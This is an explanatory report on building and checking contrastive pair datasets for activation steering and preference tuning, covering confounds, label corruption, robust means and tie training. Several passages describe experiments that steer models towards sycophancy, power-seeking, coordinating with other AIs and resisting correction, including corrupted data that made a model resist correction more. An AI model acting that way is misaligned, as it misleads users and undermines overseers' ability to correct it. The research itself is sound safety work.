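# Quality control for contrastive pair datasets used to steer language models

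## What contrastive pairs are and what is learned from them

A contrastive pair is one prompt with two responses, only one of which shows a chosen behaviour. Developers collect such pairs to change how a language model behaves. Some compute a direction from the pairs and add it to the model's internal activations while it generates text. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Others train the model to prefer one response to the other, which changes the weights. In both methods, the pairs alone define the behaviour, without a description in words, so any other property that regularly separates the two sides is also learned.

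In one contrastive pair, a user pastes in a weak essay on school uniforms and asks for feedback. One reply reads, "This is a wonderful essay. Your argument is clear and persuasive, and I would not change a word." The other reads, "I can't tell which side you are on, and your second paragraph repeats the first. Start by stating your position, then give one piece of evidence for it." The target behaviour, the one property in which the two replies should differ, is flattery. Flattery is a form of sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. The flattering reply is the positive side of the pair, meaning only that the behaviour is present, and the candid reply is the negative side.

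### Computing a steering vector

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B, a model common in this research), and each layer adds its output to these numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. In this report, "activations" means the values of the residual stream at a given layer and token.

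Suppose a researcher runs the model on the essay prompt followed by the flattering reply, records the activation at one layer, and does the same with the candid reply. If activations had only two numbers, and the replies gave (5, 2) and (1, 3), the difference would be (4, −1). Averaging such differences over many pairs gives the usual steering vector, the difference of means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_\ell(p_i, r_i^{+}) - a_\ell(p_i, r_i^{-})\right]$$

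Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $p_i$ is a prompt, $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are its positive and negative responses, and $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the candid replies among the pairs, each with its own prompt, would leave $v_\ell$ unchanged. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) writes the formula as two separate averages, over 50 positive and 50 negative samples. Pairing matters when the data is built, because it ensures that every prompt occurs once on each side. The part of the activations that comes from the topic of school uniforms therefore largely cancels. As $N$ grows, differences that vary randomly from pair to pair shrink, while those that recur stay in the vector.

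The formula doesn't specify which token's activation to use. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), who set out what became the standard method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions. The two texts in each pair share the question and options but end in different answer letters, and they took the activation at that letter. Free-text responses have no equally obvious token to use. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, compared three options: the average over all response tokens, the last response token, and the last token before the response. The third option makes sense only if the two texts already differ before the response, so for that option they kept the opposite instructions that had produced the two responses. They removed the instructions for the other two.

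The choice of prompt format, including where activations are read, changes the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats, reading some at the answer and others at the end of the prompt. The cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others. Apparently, more than one direction can increase the same behaviour, so a vector that works need not be the model's only representation of that behaviour.

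To steer, the researcher adds the vector back at the same layer while the model generates text:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the current activation and $\alpha$ is a multiplier that sets the strength. With a vector from essay pairs, a positive $\alpha$ should make feedback more flattering and a negative $\alpha$ more candid. Panickssery and colleagues tried this with a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, adding it at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea at $\alpha = 2$ and declined to recommend it at $\alpha = -2$. The average effect was more modest. Over 50 open-ended questions at the gentler settings of 1 and −1, GPT-4's rating of sycophancy, on a scale up to 10, rose from 0.58 without steering to 1.26, and fell to 0.26 in the other direction. Larger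 multipliers degraded the text, which limits how far a harder push can make up for a poor vector.

A multiplier of 2 means little by itself, because activations differ in size between layers and models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales the vector to the typical activation size at its layer, so that the multiplier gives the steering strength as a fraction of that size.

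The main alternative takes the same differences and computes their first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. When the target is a behaviour such as honesty, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) first flips the sign of every second difference. If all the differences were identical, they would have no variance and hence no principal component; reversing half of them makes the set vary along the desired vector. The result doesn't show which of the two opposite directions along that line corresponds to flattery, so a few labelled examples are needed to determine it.

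Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the single vector that, added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. It also beat the principal component on all seven behaviours in their multiple-choice tests on Llama 2 7B Chat. For refusal, the average probability of the intended answer was 87.5% with the mean difference and 64.5% with the principal component. However, their formula for the principal component leaves out the sign flips used by Zou and colleagues, so the comparison may be unfair to that method. The mean difference is the common baseline but no longer the best method available, since the technique in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) outperformed it in all twelve test settings.

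### Training on preferences

Preference tuning can use the same essay pair, with one reply labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A developer who wants honest feedback marks the candid reply as chosen. Candour is then the target behaviour, and the chosen reply serves as the positive example.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method that now goes by the initials DPO. It adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

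$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ is the rejected reply (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole reply $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before tuning, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the reference.

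At the start the two models give identical probabilities, so $g$ is zero for both replies, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss on the essay pair is about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the candid reply and halves that of the flattering one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the input to $\sigma$ is about 0.139, $\sigma$ rises to 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update raises the likelihood of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

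A reward model learns from the same pairs with a nearly identical loss. It gives each reply a numerical score, and training pushes the chosen reply's score above the rejected one's. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that score well. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses $\beta$ times $g(y)$ as the score.

In both uses only the difference between the sides carries information. A reward model that added ten points to every reply about school uniforms would have the same loss as before, since the ten points appear on both sides and cancel, much as the essay's topic cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. For DPO, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what the ideal tuned model would be:

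$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are a reply's frequencies among the chosen and rejected replies. Where they are equal, the ratio is 1 and the model does not change.

In practice, DPO depends more on the chosen replies than on the rejected ones. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen replies fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance barely changed. When they kept the gap in quality constant and improved the chosen replies, performance rose. In a dataset that prefers candid replies to flattering ones, a clumsy candid reply would therefore do more damage than a clumsy flattering one. The difference of means weights both sides equally, since swapping them only reverses the vector.

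The bigger difference between the two uses is scale. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) recounts that early steering work subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and that averaging over many pairs gave more robust vectors. Steering datasets are still small. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used about 50 pairs per behaviour, Hundia and colleagues used 128 free-text pairs, and Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 randomly drawn examples varied widely, while vectors from 200 to 500 were almost the same whichever examples were drawn, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Stable vectors can still be wrong, since 500 pairs with a shared flaw will give the same flawed vector every time.

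Preference datasets run from thousands of pairs to millions, and training on them can change every weight in the model. Braun (2026) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged. Smaller datasets are easier to check, since one person can read 128 pairs in a day or so but could not get through a million.

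### Where the pairs come from

Much steering research starts from two-option questions that a language model wrote. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) prompted a model for statements that a person with a given trait would agree with and statements the person would reject. They generated 5,000 of each and kept at most 500 of each, choosing those whose labels a second model rated most likely to be correct. Crowdworkers checked examples from 133 of these datasets and judged 95.5% of the labels correct. The sycophancy questions have a slightly different format, opening with a user's biography and opinions before asking whether the model agrees.

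To turn a question into a pair, the researcher appends a different answer to each of two copies. The essay prompt would list an option (A) that calls the essay excellent and an option (B) that calls it unfinished, and the two sides would differ by a single letter, about as close a match as text allows. But if the flattering answer were always (A), the vector would partly encode the letter, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) assigned the letters at random in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. A single letter also captures little of a behaviour that has to hold over a whole reply.

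For full replies, researchers often have a model write both sides under opposite system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. One system prompt would tell the model to flatter the essay's author and the other to be candid. Hundia and colleagues built their free-text pairs this way. They had first tried having an external model edit an existing reply into a matching and a non-matching version, but found that this method suited their behaviours poorly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they used descriptions of a character instead of system prompts. They combined 20 prompts with 5 phrasings of the description to get 100 generations per persona. A language model prompted to act as a judge then scored each generation from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, and they kept only those that passed on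 both. According to them, the difference of means yields a meaningful direction only with this filter.

Preference data mostly come from rankings of sampled answers. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. In related work, a language model marks the better one using a written rubric. The model that produces the answers is not told to make either one flattering or candid. The two replies to the essay may differ in tone, accuracy, layout and length at once, and the label records only which one the rater preferred, which may well be the flattering reply if the rater enjoys praise.

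Several flaws recur in such data, and the essay pair could have any of them. Persona leakage is text that reveals or performs the role assigned to the writer model, as when the flattering reply begins "As your biggest admirer". A refusal occurs when the model declines to praise bad work, which leaves the positive side without flattery. Repetition can mean that one reply loops or that hundreds of replies share a stock opening. A contrast is weak when the "candid" reply is nearly as kind as the flattering one. It is confounded when something else separates the sides just as reliably, such as exclamation marks in all the praise. The essay pair already shows length bias, since its candid reply has 28 words and its flattering reply has 18, because criticism tends to come with reasons. If candid replies are longer throughout the dataset, a flattery vector will point partly towards short replies,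 and a model tuned to prefer candour will partly learn to write long ones.

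## How flawed pairs change the learned direction

Suppose that in every essay pair the flattering reply is also the shorter one. The difference between their activations then has three ingredients: flattery, shortness, and whatever is peculiar to that pair, such as a turn of phrase. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives

$$v = t + \sum_k c_k + \varepsilon_N$$

where $t$ is the target component, $c_k$ is the average contribution of confound $k$, and $\varepsilon_N$ is what remains of the random differences. The formula assumes that properties of a text make separate contributions that add up, which is only roughly true of activations.

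Only the last term depends on the number of pairs. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) gives a bound on the sampling error in a mean: its expected squared length is at most the total variance of the data divided by $N$. Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore halves the noise. The confounds are also averages, so collecting more pairs of the same kind measures them more precisely but does not remove them.

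Let the target component have length 3, and let shortness add a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The vector is then (3, 4), its length is 5, and its cosine with the target direction is 3/5, or 0.6. To see the noise as well, suppose the random part of a single difference has a typical length of 20, so that the average noise has a squared length of 400/$N$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, this noise is nearly perpendicular to both components, which gives the following cosines with the target direction:

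| Pairs | No confound | Length confound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1,600 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With 16 pairs, the two datasets look almost equally poor. Adding more pairs fixes one but leaves the other at 0.6. Stronger steering doesn't help that dataset either, because steering adds 4 units of shortness for every 3 units of flattery at any multiplier.

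Because $c_k$ is an average, a confound can shift it without occurring in every pair. A gap of 8 in half the pairs and none in the rest shifts it as much as a gap of 4 in every pair. If the flattering reply is shorter in half the pairs and longer by as much in the other half, the length component cancels in the average and only adds noise. Tan and colleagues relied on this cancellation when they assigned answer letters at random.

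A deliberately added confound changes the learned direction much as the formula predicts. In a small experiment on ten concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compared two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. The steering vector was a concept's mean activation minus the average over all the concepts. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the topic component accounts for the loss.

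The paper's proposed method keeps only the directions in which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. This cut the cosine with the topic to 0.071 and restored the score to 0.543. The method needs data on other concepts but no topic labels. It would presumably keep a confound that occurs only in the target's examples, such as short replies that appear only in the flattery data.

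### When a fraction of the pairs is bad

A confound can affect every pair in a dataset even when all the labels are correct. Other flaws affect only some pairs, and how they change the learned direction depends on what those pairs contribute to the average.

If a random fraction $p$ of the pairs have their labels swapped, those pairs contribute $-v$ instead of $v$, and the result is

$$(1-p)\,v - p\,v = (1-2p)\,v$$

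Swapping 10% of the labels shortens the steering vector to 80% of its original length, and swapping 30% shortens it to 40%. At 50% the vector is zero, and above 50% it points the opposite way. Below 50% the direction doesn't change, so a researcher with 30% of labels swapped can restore the original vector by multiplying it by 2.5. This also multiplies the noise by 2.5, and offsetting that takes about six times as many pairs (1/0.4² = 6.25).

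Labelling errors that aren't random can change the direction of the learned vector. For example, if labellers mostly miss subtle flattery, the swapped pairs subtract subtle flattery from the vector, which turns it towards gushing praise.

Pairs of meaningless text contribute roughly nothing on average if the text on both sides comes from the same source. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs are meaningless and the remaining pairs alone would give the vector $v$, the learned vector shrinks to roughly $(1-p)\,v$ and keeps its direction.

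Pairs that show another behaviour do turn the vector. If $u$ is the vector for that behaviour, the mixture is $(1-p)\,v + p\,u$. Take $v$ and $u$ to be of length 1 with a cosine of −0.67 between them, and replace 30% of the pairs. Along $v$, the mixture has 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.50. At right angles to $v$ it has 0.3 × 0.74, or about 0.22. Its length is therefore 0.55 and its cosine with the clean vector about 0.91. For 30% bad pairs of each kind, ignoring noise, the arithmetic gives:

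| What the bad pairs contain | Length kept | Cosine with clean vector |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Random text | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| An opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| A related behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Mixing in pairs that show a related behaviour barely changes the vector, but it raises the vector's cosine with that behaviour from 0.80 to 0.90. Steering towards the target therefore also brings in more of the related behaviour.

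### Corruption in real steering data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted steering datasets and measured the damage. They used three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, and six behaviours, including seeking power, seeking wealth, coordinating with other AI systems and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 multiple-choice pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. The main measure was the gap between the model's raw scores for the positive and negative answers. They tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and then kept it fixed, so a vector that had only become shorter counted as worse.

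Corrupting up to 10–20% of the pairs usually did little harm to steering, whatever the kind of corruption. Beyond that, the effect depended on the kind, roughly as the arithmetic suggests. Sentences of random characters, matched to the real data in length, mainly shortened the vector and hardly changed its direction. In most cases they had little effect on steering, even at high levels. Swapped labels shortened the vector much more, and above 20% they clearly weakened steering for most behaviours. Retuning the steering strength would undo most of the harm in both cases.

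Pairs from another behaviour changed the vector's direction as well as its length. In the Llama model, the clean vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67. When Anderson and colleagues replaced some of the coordination pairs with pairs for resisting correction, steering towards coordination weakened and the model resisted correction more. With 30% replaced, the formula gives a cosine of −0.31 between the new coordination vector and the clean vector for resisting correction, so steering suppresses that resistance less than before. The Mistral and OLMo models also lost some of the coordination effect but, in this example, did not resist correction more. The models differed in this way in only a minority of cases.

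Injecting a related behaviour produced smaller and less regular changes. In several cases it improved steering towards the target, perhaps because the mixed data captured a broader concept, but it also pushed the model towards the injected behaviour. A developer who tested only the target behaviour would see nothing wrong, or even an improvement. A general ability test would not help much either, since scores on 100 general-knowledge questions barely changed.

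The team also repeated two of the experiments with 8,068 training pairs. The results varied less from run to run, but the corruption did as much harm as before, just as the decomposition implies.

The 10–20% tolerance for faulty pairs comes from multiple-choice data, in which the two sides differ very little apart from the answer. Free-text data may tolerate fewer faulty pairs. The tolerance also assumes that the faulty pairs are a minority and the rest are sound, so no such threshold applies to a length gap that runs through the whole dataset.

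### Averages that resist outliers

If a minority of bad pairs causes the damage, replacing the ordinary average with a robust mean might remove their influence. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with Lee and Valiant's robust mean, which they applied to the positive and negative activations separately before subtracting.

Anderson and Phillips describe a practical version of a robust mean estimator. It splits half of the data into ten chunks, averages each chunk, and takes the median of the ten averages in every dimension as a rough centre. It then sets aside the points farthest from this centre and uses the remaining points in the other half of the data to correct the estimate. The user has to say in advance what fraction of the data might be bad.

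With up to 30% random text, this estimator matched the vector from clean pairs alone. With swapped labels, it came close to the clean result except at 40%, mainly by restoring the vector's length. It also removed most of the effect of opposed behaviours and did almost no harm on clean data.

The estimator was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the target. When power-seeking pairs were mixed into wealth-seeking data, it treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers and discounted them. The resulting vector was closer to power-seeking than the plain average was.

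Median of means, pruning each dimension separately, and quantum entropy scoring all performed worse than the Lee–Valiant estimator. Most gave nearly the same result as the ordinary mean of the corrupted data, and some found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to data that doesn't follow the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and to having too few examples relative to the number of dimensions. Too few examples can't be the whole explanation, because the Lee–Valiant estimator repaired only part of the damage even with 8,068 pairs. Subtracting within each pair before taking a robust mean gave no consistent improvement and typically did worse.

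Bad points are hard to detect partly because of the geometry of high dimensions. In a bell-shaped cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, a typical point lies about 64 units from the centre (the square root of 4,096). A tight cluster of bad points can lie at the same distance, so its distance from the centre isn't enough to identify it. If that cluster makes up 10% of the data, it still moves the mean by about 6.4 units.

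A robust mean cannot remove a confound that nearly all the pairs share. If nearly every flattering reply is short, the short replies are the typical points, and a robust estimate of their centre still gives (3, 4). The estimator might even discard the pairs with long flattering replies as outliers, although they would have counteracted the bias.

### Removing unwanted features from the vector

Another repair also leaves the data unchanged but uses a sparse autoencoder to work on the content of the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as praise or legal language.

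Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged each feature separately over the positive and negative examples and kept the 1,000 to 10,000 features whose averages differed most. They set the other features to zero, rebuilt the activations, and took the difference of means as usual. Their success rate was the increase in the share of outputs that matched the desired behaviour, over 50 prompts for each behaviour.

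With 1,000 features, the success rate rose for five of the six behaviours. It rose from 38% to 46% for AI coordination and from 16% to 22% for sycophancy, but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. One answer in 50 is 2 percentage points, so these changes amount to between one and four answers. The best number of features also varied between behaviours, and choosing the best of four settings after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is.

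Even where the gains are real, this procedure removes noise but not confounds, because it keeps whatever separates the two sides most strongly. In the essay data, a feature for short text would easily pass and might rank above the features for flattery.

Removing a confound requires deciding which features don't belong. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses written explanations of what each feature responds to. It subtracts features whose explanations mark them as spurious and adds features that the limited data missed but whose explanations fit the target. In principle, this can remove the shortness from (3, 4). The results depend on the quality of the explanations, and the method can remove only confounds that the autoencoder represents as separate features.

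### Why a working vector can come from flawed data

Steering with the vector learned from a dataset and checking only the target behaviour can miss side effects. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is its push towards flattery and its second is its push towards shorter replies. A test that scores only flattery may rate (3, 0) and (3, 4) the same, although (3, 4) also makes every reply shorter.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

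$$\Delta o \approx \alpha\, J v$$

where $J$ is a matrix that records how sensitive each output score is to each number in the activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically. Imagine a model with three numbers in its activations whose output depends only on the first two. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 7) would have exactly the same effect, although the cosine between them is only 0.58. Behaviour alone can't show which of the two the researcher has, and the term for this is non-identifiability.

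One study tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model, using 50 contrastive pairs per trait. The researchers added random directions at right angles to the steering vector and compared the trait scores of the generated texts with those from the original vector. The scores differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. The researchers also compared the difference of means with a principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

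The evidence for strict equivalence is weaker than these figures suggest. The random directions in the main test had length 1 regardless of the steering vector's length, so the disturbance may have been relatively small. When Venkatesh and Kurapath matched the lengths in a separate test, the added direction moved the model's output scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. In a test across different kinds of prompts, the gap reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attributed to noisy classifiers. Their estimate that 86–94% of the activation space has no effect on the output rests on how activations varied over 200 prompts. That many prompts can't reveal more than 200 active dimensions, and variation in activations doesn't measure effects on the output.

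Good evidence shows that many different directions can move the same trait score. Braun and colleagues found this with seven prompt formats, and Anderson and colleagues found it when they rotated a vector away from its clean direction by chosen angles. Performance declined gradually as the angle grew, with wide variation between trials, so a cone of directions around the clean one steers reasonably well. A vector with a moderate confound can lie inside that cone.

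A successful steering test therefore shows that the target component is present, but it does not detect confounds unless it measures them too. An extra component that has no effect on the test prompts may still affect the model on other prompts, because $J$ depends on the prompt.

### The same flaw in preference tuning

DPO contains no step that subtracts activations, but its first update is also a difference of averages. Training moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Rafailov and colleagues derived the gradient of the DPO loss, which in the notation used earlier is

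$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_l)-g(y_w)\,]\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

At the start, the factor with $\sigma$ is one half for every pair, so the expression reduces to $-\beta/2$ times the result of subtracting the average gradient for the rejected replies from the average gradient for the chosen ones. The first step therefore makes everything typical of chosen replies more likely and everything typical of rejected replies less likely.

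Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work this out for a simplified model that scores each reply by a weighted sum of features, such as candour and length. Near the start, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $\phi$ lists a reply's features. Suppose the chosen essay replies exceed the rejected ones by 3 units of candour and 4 units of length on average. The first step then raises the weight on length by a third more than the weight on candour. The loss falls whenever the chosen reply gains on the rejected one, and it contains nothing about the reason. Any feature that predicts the label is a way to lower it.

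A feature can also gain weight when its average difference is zero, if it varies together with the target. Moya and colleagues call this correlation leakage, and it happens because later updates concentrate on pairs that the model doesn't yet rank confidently. Suppose the target is candour. Half the pairs have a candour gap of 3 and a chosen reply that is one unit longer, while the other half have a candour gap of 1 and a chosen reply that is one unit shorter. Length is balanced overall, so the first update gives it no weight. But the pairs with the smaller candour gap soon dominate the updates, and in those the chosen reply is the shorter one. Their equations then give candour and length weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the model learns to prefer short replies. Balancing a feature's average is therefore a weaker safeguard in preference tuning than in a difference of means.

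As with steering, more data doesn't help. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the research team's summary of this work, describes a neural network trained on pairs in which irrelevant features were correlated with quality. When the researchers reversed that correlation in the test data, the network picked the better option about 25% of the time, well below chance, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

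Researchers trained a small Llama model to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better, but in the training data, details such as the street number also correlated almost perfectly with quality. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases like those in training, 74% of cases without the correlation, and 64% of cases where it was reversed. These correlations are stronger than those in most real data, so the drops in accuracy are at the upper end of what a developer should expect.

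The way a developer builds real preference data can introduce a feature that predicts the label. If one model writes all the chosen replies and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit particular to one writer predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared such data with pairs built using a pool of models and a separate judge, keeping the prompts and the underlying quality gap the same. The training curves differed substantially, and the paper attributes the poor results with a single pair of writers to signals specific to those writers. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the curves and doesn't identify the signals.

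Discarding flawed pairs doesn't necessarily remove a feature that the remaining pairs share. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tuned a model to prefer reference answers to its own answers, about two thirds of which were already factually correct. In their illustration, five pairs share the same difference in style, and only two of them also contain a factual difference. Ordinary DPO accumulates 5 units of style and 2 of fact. Dropping the three pairs without a factual difference would still leave 2 units of style. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead cancel the style component by reversing those three pairs and giving each a weight of two thirds. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the style gap is the same in every pair.

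Adding pairs can have a similar balancing effect. In tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose, the developer adds pairs of equally good replies (ties) that differ in other respects and labels them at random. The model can do well on these pairs only if those differences don't affect its choice. Adding ties with large irrelevant differences to the hotel data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% and left it at 92% on cases like those in training. The developer doesn't need to identify the confounds, but the method works only if the ties happen to differ in them.

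The choice of ties also matters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on the ordinary pairs, then picked the ties on which it showed the strongest unjustified preference. In a related hotel test, 500 of these ties gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlations were reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random. Both experiments used artificial data, so the researchers could construct replies of equal quality. With real essay feedback, someone would have to judge that two replies are equally candid even though one is twice as long, and a judge who favours long replies would get those cases wrong.

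## Writing pairs that differ in one thing

Removing a confound from a finished dataset requires someone to know about it, or to find pairs that are tied on the target trait but happen to differ in the confound. A developer who controls how the pairs are created can often keep the confound out from the start.

Venkatesh and Kurapath publish one example pair for each of their five traits. For formality, the positive side is the instruction "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and the negative side is "Text a friend about how the quarter went". Besides formality, the two differ in audience (colleagues or a friend), medium (email or text message), expected length, and task, since only the performance summary needs figures. If the other 49 pairs follow this pattern, their average is partly a vector for office email. A formality classifier would still score it well, because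 office email is formal.

The other examples have similar weaknesses. The politeness pair changes the recipient as well as the tone, since the diplomatic reply is to a colleague and the blunt one is to "someone". In the truthfulness pair, one side summarises an event and the other makes up details about it, which people also do when writing fiction. In the agreeableness pair, a warm reply supports a colleague's proposal and a sharp one opposes it, so tone and verdict change together.

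A developer can repair the formality pair by writing both replies to a single prompt, such as "Write two sentences to the sales team about this quarter." The formal reply could be "Sales increased by 4 percent this quarter. We expect similar results in the next quarter, provided that costs remain stable." The informal one could be "Sales went up 4 percent this quarter. We expect pretty much the same next quarter if costs don't go crazy." Both have 20 words and give the same readers the same figure and forecast. They still differ in contractions, slang and word length. Whether longer words are part of formality or a confound depends on what the developer wants the vector for, so the developer has to define the target behaviour before writing the pairs.

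The next prompt can be a text message to a friend, again with a formal and an informal reply. If every prompt were about office email, the replies in each pair would still differ only in formality, but the vector might represent just the formality of office email.

### One prompt for both sides

When the target is a simple quality, a template can hold everything else fixed. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to supply 100 subjects per concept for sentence pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ only in the last word. The drawback is that the vector may represent little more than that word.

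*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* extends the idea to behaviours. Each pair puts the same prompt into a shared template, with one side expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. Even so, the dominant side effects of steering on all three models were changes in how elaborate or terse the replies were. It is unclear whether this came from the pairs or from how the models represent the behaviours.

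Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, did not require the two examples in a pair to share a prompt. They wanted steered models to produce toxic, sycophantic or otherwise faulty text for training detectors. For each concept, they made a pool of faulty examples and a pool of sound ones, then randomly paired 128 from each. The source data for sycophancy and hallucination was already paired, so they split up those pairs first.

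Pairing prompts at random requires many more pairs if topics vary a lot. Suppose the topic of a prompt typically moves the activation three times as far as all other random variation combined. If the prompts in each pair are unrelated, the effect of topic no longer cancels, and the total variance is ten times as large (3² + 1² against 1²). The researcher then needs ten times as many pairs for the same precision, so 128 unmatched pairs give about the same precision as 13 matched ones.

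That calculation assumes both pools cover the same topics. One of the concepts was unfaithfulness, meaning answers that a source document doesn't support. If some kinds of document lead to more unsupported answers, document type becomes a confound. The vectors were still of some use. Detectors trained on steered text beat those trained on text from adversarial prompts for three of the four concepts, though in only 41 of 136 configurations. Deshpande and colleagues didn't run the same test with matched prompts, so we don't know how much random matching hurt the vectors.

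### One writer or two

Using the same prompt for both sides of a pair does little good if the two responses come from different sources. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, a public preference dataset, uses GPT-4's answers as the chosen side and those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model as the rejected side. This method is popular because nobody has to label the answers, but any consistent difference between the two models' answers then predicts the label.

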